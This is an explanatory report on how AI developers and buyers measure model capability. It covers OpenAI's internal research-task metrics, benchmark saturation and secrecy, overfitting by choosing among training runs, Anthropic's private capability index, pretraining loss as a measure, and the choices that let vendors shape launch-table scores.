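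### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

AI developers are especially interested in whether models can do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days.

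Part of the evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents in their daily work. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for several ranges of task length. However, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the success rate on those tasks measures the combined performance of agents and researchers.

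The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier finds 45 successes, 15 failures and 40 unclear outcomes. The reported success rate would be 45 out of 60, or 75%. The true rate could be as low as 45% if all the unclear cases were failures, or as high as 85% if all were successes. OpenAI did not publish how many outcomes were unclear, so the size of this problem is unknown.

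A fixed suite gives every model the same tasks, but researchers choose what to delegate. As they learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. Or they may become more ambitious and delegate harder tasks, which lowers the rate. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

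OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Like revenue, these figures measure how much people use the models, so an agent that works for hours and fails still adds to the total. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown significantly since 2025.

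The company calls its measurements preliminary. They are better evidence than a test score that agents have become part of real research, since researchers keep using the agents on work that matters. But the tasks, the tools and the researchers' habits all changed during the same months, so a test score is better evidence of how much a particular model has improved.

### Suites that buyers keep

A business that buys AI needs to know how the product handles the business's own documents and customers. Fortune (2025) advises companies to test with real queries and files, and to write artificial cases when real data is scarce or sensitive. Its example is Salesforce, which built an internal benchmark for customer relationship management. OpenAI tells business customers to begin with a small team that defines what a great result looks like, then measure and improve.

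Buyers have little reason to share the tests they build. In TechRadar's *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, an executive at the start-up Kaon AI argues that private evaluation is becoming part of a company's competitive advantage. A buyer that knows which cheap model can handle its paperwork may not want competitors to find out.

A buyer's test can be poor even though the buyer has no product to promote. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten platforms for running AI agents. Each vendor demonstrated its platform on three kinds of work: analysing the risk that a trading partner fails to pay, answering questions from retrieved documents, and automating processes. A panel of the bank's staff scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including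 memory, planning and ease of use. H2O.ai came first with 69.2 points out of 90, and Squid AI came last with 32.0.

The nine scores turned out to measure much the same thing. Ali and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when scores on different questions rise and fall together. In its standardised form:

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of qualities and r is the average correlation between two of them. The bank's alpha was 0.98, which for nine qualities implies an average correlation of about 0.84. Ali and colleagues doubt that abilities as different as memory and support for connection standards would correlate so strongly. They think a polished demonstration raised all of a vendor's scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Some vendors may have been better at everything, but the halo effect can't be ruled out from the bank's data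 because the panel mostly scored what it saw in assisted demonstrations.

In the risk-analysis demonstrations, the panel judged how well each platform could adapt to the subject, not whether its answers were correct, because the vendors were not risk specialists. Ali and colleagues recommend that buyers ask for separate evidence of each quality and run the platforms repeatedly under controlled conditions. The bank's results are still useful for eliminating the weakest candidates, because the platforms fell into three clear groups that stayed the same when different qualities got more weight.

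### Does secrecy slow saturation?

If saturation came mainly from models memorising answers, tests with hidden tasks should take longer to saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 60 text-based benchmarks. It looked for links between saturation and 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and whether its test data was public.

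They measured saturation by comparing the best model's score with the fifth-best:

saturation index = exp(−(gap between the scores ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the likely effect of chance. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the saturation index is 0.93 with 100 tasks and 0.47 with 10,000. The study's finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated therefore follows partly from the formula.

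Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups still differed in age, so the study can't establish that expert authorship was the cause.

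Hidden test data made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that privacy alone does not prevent it. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding the data halved the saturation rate, from 48% to 24%, at least two of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the study would probably miss the effect. The sample also included only benchmarks with public documentation and leaderboards, so it is weak evidence about suites whose results never leave the company.

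Secret tests are still likely to saturate. Developers can train on similar problems without seeing the originals, as Burnham warned. Models can also get better at the task, in which case saturation is good news. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated quickly even though nearly all of its problems were secret.

Secrecy helps more with contamination than with saturation. A model that has never seen a task can't recite its answer, as models did for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A high score on secret tasks has to come from solving them, perhaps after practice on similar ones. A hidden test may therefore saturate as quickly as a public one but provide better evidence until then.

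Testing a competitor's model can weaken this protection, because the tester usually has to send the tasks to the competitor's computers. Some evaluators of Claude Fable 5 held back their private prompts because of Anthropic's new data retention policy, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*. This kept the prompts secret but made the tests less complete.

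### Overfitting by choosing among training runs

A company can overfit a private suite without training on it. Developers produce many versions of a model, with different data or training settings, and must choose between them. Amazon, for example, describes testing its Nova models on public and private datasets, improving the model or the tests, and repeating. A company that keeps the version with the best score on its suite selects for luck as well as ability.

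Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model. If it could test them on an unlimited number of tasks, they would solve 50% on average, and their true success rates would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 percentage points. The real suite has only 100 tasks, which adds a chance error with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 20 results is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so:

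expected best score = 50 + 1.87 × √(3² + 5²) ≈ 61%

Only about 26% of the 11-point lead, or 3 points, is real. This share is the variance in true ability divided by the total variance, or 3² ÷ (3² + 5²). The chosen version's true success rate is therefore about 53%, and the suite overstates it by 8 points. The table compares this with a suite of 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks in the suite | Chance error | Best version's score | Its true success rate |
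|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 61% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 56% | 55% |

With the larger suite, the company gets a lower score but picks a better model. Running the 100 tasks several times would help less than adding new ones. Repetition averages out the luck of each attempt, but it doesn't correct for a version that happens to be good at those particular tasks.

Selection also distorts comparisons with competitors. Suppose a rival's model has a true success rate of 55%. The company did not use its suite to choose that model, so the rival should score about 55% on average. On the 100-task suite, the company's own model would appear 6 points ahead, although it is really about 2 points behind. This could contribute to results like Ergo's, which were better than Kimi's on internal tests and worse on public ones, but there is no evidence that Amazon chose Ergo this way. The company's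 assurance that it kept the tasks out of training does not address this distortion.

Developers also use public benchmarks to choose between versions, so those scores can be too high for the same reason. But an outsider can write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the score holds up. With a private suite, the owner has to do this. It can set aside some of the tasks, choose the model using the rest, and report the score on the tasks it set aside. This stops working if the company tries another version whenever that score is disappointing, because the tasks it set aside then become part of the selection too.

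## How do companies turn private results into one capability figure?

It is hard to track progress for several years with one internal test suite, because the company replaces old tasks and strong models eventually solve most of the rest. The company has to combine results from many tests, including some that its oldest models never took. Anthropic does this with a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Google DeepMind has its own index. OpenAI has published a different kind of figure, a measure of how well its models predict text before they are trained to do tasks.

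### The ECI formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They gave each model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two numbers, its difficulty and its steepness. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 (e is about 2.718). Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, because its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With an ability of 155, the exponent is −0.2 × 5 = −1 and the expected score is 73%. With an ability of 165, the expected score is 95%.

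The curve flattens near the top, so another 10 points of ability, from 165 to 175, would raise the score only from 95% to 99%. Saturated tests therefore give poor estimates of ability. On this benchmark, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated ability by 0.2 points when the score is near 50%, but by about 2 points when it is near 97%.

How steeply a test's scores rise with ability depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Scores rise more gradually on a test with a wide mix of easy and hard tasks, so it can separate models over a wider range of ability.

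### How overlapping tests link models

Two models can have ECI scores on the same scale even if they have no test in common. The table shows five models' scores on three mathematics tests, taken from Epoch AI's data. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for strong pupils, and the FrontierMath column covers the tiers below Tier 4. A dash means the data contain no score.

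| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70% | – | – | 116.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | – | 9% | 2% | 133.6 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% | 150.0 |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini were both tested on GSM8K and the mock AIME. Their results show how much harder the mock AIME is. Given that difference, GPT-5's mock AIME score places it far above Llama 2.

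Suppose, for example, that an easy test and a hard test both have a steepness of 0.2. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its ability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder. If model C scores 50% on the hard test, it is 20 points more capable than A.

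That result depends entirely on B's scores. If B had scored 92% on the easy test by luck, the estimated gap between A and C would be 22 points. With many linking models, such errors tend to cancel out.

A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, adjusting them until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

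The fit alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 points to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the steepnesses. Epoch AI therefore fixes two scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Differences between scores are meaningful, as are changes in how fast the best score rises, but a single score has no meaning by itself. Scores can shift slightly when new results are added.

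A single figure also hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own field, and that developers can raise a score by training for the benchmarks.

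### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic introduced its version, the AECI, in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a report on a new model's tests and risks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the card's method, the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined these data with Epoch AI's public data, but few models and tests appear in both sets. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores, just as the gap between A and C was uncertain when it depended on B.

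One clear advantage of private tests is that a company can write new ones as soon as the old ones become too easy for its models, while the people who maintain a public index have to wait for somebody to publish harder benchmarks. Even so, most of the tests in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic also found that different reasonable choices of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

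Anthropic uses the index to look for a speed-up in AI development, which could be a sign that AI is helping to build its successors. It fits two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models over time, one before a chosen model and one after it. The comparison is:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the split ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast as before. The summary gives the results for three choices of split:

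| Split at | Earlier slope, points per year | Later slope, points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio is much higher for the last split because the later line covers only the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If a model lands 5.8 points above the old trend, that surplus adds about 35 points a year to the slope when spread over two months, but only about 12 when spread over the six months from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

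The 5.8 points are Anthropic's own estimate, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it. Dividing by the slope converts points to time:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 5.1 months

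Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule, and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead. If the Mythos Preview score were off by up to 2 points either way, the model would be about three to seven months ahead.

The earlier slope was 15.7 in one card and 13.6 in the next, although both lines end at Opus 4.6. A calibration error probably explains most of the difference. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's blog post, points out that Anthropic first gave the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June original. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card, and the October version scores 132.9 on the corrected scale. If GPT-5 was the other fixed point, the error stretched the gap between the two models from 17.1 points to 20, enlarging every difference by 17%. A slope of 13.6 would then have appeared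 as 15.9. The slope ratio is unaffected because the error stretches both slopes equally.

### A jump or a faster trend

Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so its high score could be a one-off gain from size. If so, the index should go back to its old slope at a higher level, whereas after a real acceleration the gap above the old line should keep growing. Opus 4.7 was close to the old line, which fits a one-off gain. But it came out too soon after Mythos to have benefited much from any faster research.

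Later scores support a faster trend. Anthropic published a longer series in December 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, a rise of 7.5 points in three months, compared with 3.4 at the old slope. Anthropic's best unreleased model reached 186.3 in November. Three months is a short period for measuring a slope, but a single jump in April can't explain gains made after June.

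The two explanations can also be combined. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) re-estimates the trend in AECI scores using Anthropic's internal data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew a graph from that report with different sets of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well.

Anthropic attributed the Mythos result to human research rather than help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests more specifically that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one-time gain that OpenAI had already made from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed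 no such change until late 2025. If so, there is less reason to expect the rate of improvement to double again.

The speed-up could also come partly from tuning, if Anthropic uses some of the AECI's internal tests to choose between versions of a model. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's late-2025 change is also visible in the public ECI, as nostalgebraist notes, but it could still make the private slope steeper than the public one.

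The AECI is less suited to comparing companies. On Anthropic's December chart, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with publicly available ones, so some of the three-point gap may come from the settings.

### From index points to hours of work

Readers often convert index scores into METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses AECI values read off Anthropic's plot and estimates horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not have confirmed the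 second figure at the time, because the longest task in its suite took 30 hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such conversions greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. For the same models, the horizons predicted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He also considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even if his ratios are several times too high, ECI scores are a poor predictor of how long an AI system can work alone.

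### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from its own private index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that the index had risen at a steady rate, meaning a slope ratio of about 1. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, as Mythos Preview had on the AECI. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

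The two companies may have progressed differently, but their indexes also contain different tests. An index would also show a steady line if its tests missed the areas where models were improving fastest. Without the underlying scores, an outsider can't put Argon on Anthropic's scale or Mythos on Google's.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction errors after the first stage:

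loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave one a probability of 80% and the other 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, about 0.92. Perfect predictions would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so many writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

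In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in November 2026 and proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could share when they set safety standards. He argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict text. Loss is also a single number that developers can calculate before later training begins, and it saturates more slowly than a benchmark.

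The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for Astra.

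In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the loss of the released models and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This slope ratio is as sensitive to the choice of fit as Anthropic's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

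Part of that ratio comes from the low starting slope. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. From GPT-3.5 to Astra, the loss fell by about 0.23 in roughly four years, or 0.06 a year. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the next few years than the recent rate.

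Mowshowitz also mentions possible faults in the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published record may not correct for this. The test also uses fairly little text. He doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern.

### Why lower loss does not mean equal gains in ability

The loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this objection when he published his own company's record in December. His figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, show the problem clearly:

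| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the AECI, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. o3 scores higher because, like o1, it is a reasoning model that gained extra ability from reinforcement learning.

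Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in the loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and predicted their ECI scores from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement came from something other than lower loss. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its record. Ivanov cautions that closed models may behave differently.

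Averaging causes another problem because most tokens in a program are routine and only a few determine whether it works. Suppose those few are 1% of the text, and a new model raises their probability from 10% to 90%. This could make a broken program work, and it lowers the loss by 0.022, about as much as OpenAI's fell in a year before the break. Raising the probability of every token slightly, for example from 50% to 51.1%, would lower the loss equally but might make no visible difference.

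METR has noticed the same mismatch in the trends. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used the MCI to track public models. In a later note, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Models can write at length in the tests behind both indexes, but the loss measures only how well they predict existing text. The researchers hypothesize that progress at using long reasoning could therefore have raised the indexes before 2026 while the loss stayed nearly flat.

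Loss figures from different companies are not comparable either. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 in Anthropic's record and Astra has a loss of 0.761 in OpenAI's, but the two companies measured loss on different text. Within Anthropic's record, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while the AECI rose by 4.7 points.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough, which would also give a company close to the limit a reason to want a worse figure. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be highly capable in every other way. Kaplan argues that a developer could worsen its loss at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for it. To lower its ECI score, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or misreport its results,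 and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the misreporting.

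## What can go wrong when the seller runs the test?

In a vendor-run evaluation, the company selling a model tests it and reports the results. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish how good their models are. News outlets pass the figures on quickly. On the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Franzen (2026) reproduced the company's table of scores in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

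A seller can mislead without publishing a false number, because every score depends on choices about how to run and report the test.

### Choices that move a score

The seller chooses which benchmarks to show. Suppose a seller's model and a rival's are equally good, and the seller compares them on 20 benchmarks where chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it publishes only the nine results that most favour its own model, its model will appear to lead by about 2.5 points on average.

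The choice of metric can matter even more. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out 108 long jobs on a computer. Anthropic's launch table lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%, a score that includes credit for partly finished jobs. When only complete successes count, the same model scores 44.3% at maximum effort, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page that also lists results from other tests.

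The harness can change the gap between competitors. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's figures for Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% in OpenAI's table and 82.7% in Anthropic's harness, and Claude Mythos 5 scores 84.3% and 88.0%, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8%, so it leads Mythos 5 by 4.5 points using OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5, but by only 0.8 points using Anthropic's.

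Effort settings give the seller similar freedom. Maximum effort usually produces the best score, but not always. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it, to say that the model had done best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not maximum. A seller that reports the best setting's score for each test will get higher scores overall than any single setting can produce. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools adjust effort in ways that a tester can't see or correct, so outsiders sometimes can't hold it constant.

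The number of attempts matters because a model that fails once may succeed on another try. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, its average score is 30% however often the tester repeats the test. But if a task counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%

The seller also has to decide how to score runs that crash, time out or trigger a safety filter. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 100 tasks, and the model solves 54 of the other 90. The score is 54% if blocked tasks count as failures and 60% if they are left out. If an older model takes over the blocked tasks and solves four of them, the score is 58%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* discloses in a footnote that Opus 4.8 took over whenever a filter blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5 on a test called Frontier-Bench. Customers can turn on the same fallback, so the score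 fairly describes the product, but part of it comes from a different model. The footnote also names the harness and reports that the score is an average over five attempts.

The company also makes these choices for the models in the comparison columns. It has a strong incentive to find the best settings for its new model, and much less incentive to do so for a competitor's model or for the older one it hopes customers will replace.

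### The Claude Opus 5.5 launch table

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, sixty days after Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the new model matches the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 in most kinds of work and is 40% cheaper to run than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, lists the nine results in the launch table:

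| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 29.0% | 58.7% | 29.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 66.4% | 14.1 points |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 40.0% | 13.1 points |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.6% | 57.8% | 11.2 points |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 74.0% | 81.8% | 7.8 points |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 48.0% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |
| Chartography (with tools) | 83.4% | 89.0% | 5.6 points |
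| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 63.6% | 67.7% | 4.1 points |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 1708 | 1846 | 138 rating points |

Maier concentrates on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research. The new model scored twice as high as the old one, which is surprising because its name suggests a small upgrade. He thinks either the new model is that much better at scientific work or Anthropic tested the old one under conditions that didn't suit it. According to Maier, the launch page states that testing used maximum effort but doesn't give the effort setting for the Opus 5 column, so the table might compare two settings as well as two models. He stresses that he has found an omission and has no evidence of deceit.

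The concern is reasonable, because raising a model's effort setting can produce gains as large as most of those in the table. On Cursor's leaderboard, Opus 5.5 scores 14.1 points higher on CursorBench at maximum effort than at low effort. That is more than the 11.2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's table.

However, outside results rule out this explanation for the row that worried Maier. The Terminal-Bench team, which built the science benchmark with researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, published a score of 30.0% for Opus 5 in August, before Opus 5.5 came out. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists that result as a maximum-effort run in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. With the same tool and effort setting, Opus 5.5 scores 63.3%. Opus 5's score at full effort is therefore close to the 29.0% Anthropic reported, whatever setting Anthropic used, and the gain on the leaderboard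 is slightly larger than the one Anthropic advertised. The leaderboard gain is also about seven times its standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation either.

The leaderboard has some ties to the seller. Ludwig Schmidt, one of the benchmark's leaders, works at both Stanford and Anthropic, and Anthropic was one of several companies that donated computing credits for the tests.

A more important problem is that the organisers used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to make sure the tasks they selected were hard enough, which puts those two models at a disadvantage. Suppose an old model and a new one each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks, including 45 that both solve. If the organisers randomly remove 40 of the tasks that the old model solved, about 30 of them will be tasks that the new model solved too. The old model then solves 20 of the remaining 60 tasks (33%) and the new one solves about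 30 (50%), even though they did equally well on the original 100.

Some of the gain over Opus 5 may come from this kind of selection. But the organisers finished the task set before Fable 5.1 came out, so the selection didn't lower that model's score, which was 40%. Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher. It is clearly much better at these tasks, even if "twice as good as Opus 5" overstates the improvement.

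The other rows are harder to check. At least three of the Opus 5 figures (for Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam) match those Anthropic published three weeks earlier, at the launch of Fable 5.1, so Anthropic didn't lower those scores to make Opus 5.5 look better. The OSWorld 2.0 figure for Opus 5 fell from 75.4% in the earlier announcement to 74.0% in the later one, which makes the new model's gain look 1.4 points larger.

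Maier's complaint about missing settings also applies to the claim about cost. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) explains that the price per token fell by 20% and that the default effort setting dropped from high to medium. After a 20% price cut, a customer must use 25% fewer tokens to save 40% overall, and the lower default accounts for most of that reduction in tokens. The scores in the table come from runs at maximum effort. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 at that setting used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run. At medium effort, it matched Opus 5's best score for a little over a fifth of the cost. Both of Anthropic's claims hold up, but a customer can't expect the top scores and the 40% saving at the same time.

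### Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Comparisons between companies raise more problems because several sellers are making the choices. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared their announcements. On DeepSWE, which tests long software engineering tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Someone who read only these scores would conclude that Meta had the best programming model and that Anthropic was far behind.

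The four numbers come from separate experiments. Each company tested its own new model with its own set-up, then took the scores in the other columns from elsewhere. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table gives Fable 5.1 the same 67.4% as Anthropic's system card, and its rows for two other tests repeat whole sequences of figures from Anthropic's announcement. Marie infers that OpenAI copied them.

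Copying a rival's published score is acceptable in itself, and Marie thinks it can be fairer than testing the rival's model in an unfamiliar or badly adjusted harness. But the comparison favours the seller when its own model gets the newest harness and the highest effort setting, while its rivals' scores come from older runs with less favourable settings.

The four models' scores on DeepSWE range from 67.4% to 75.4%, a spread of 8 points. Lu and colleagues changed a model's score on their own programming test by up to 8.4 points by changing only the harness. Differences in set-up could therefore account for the whole ranking, although nobody has shown that they do. The announcements are better evidence that all four models are good at this kind of work than that one of them is best.

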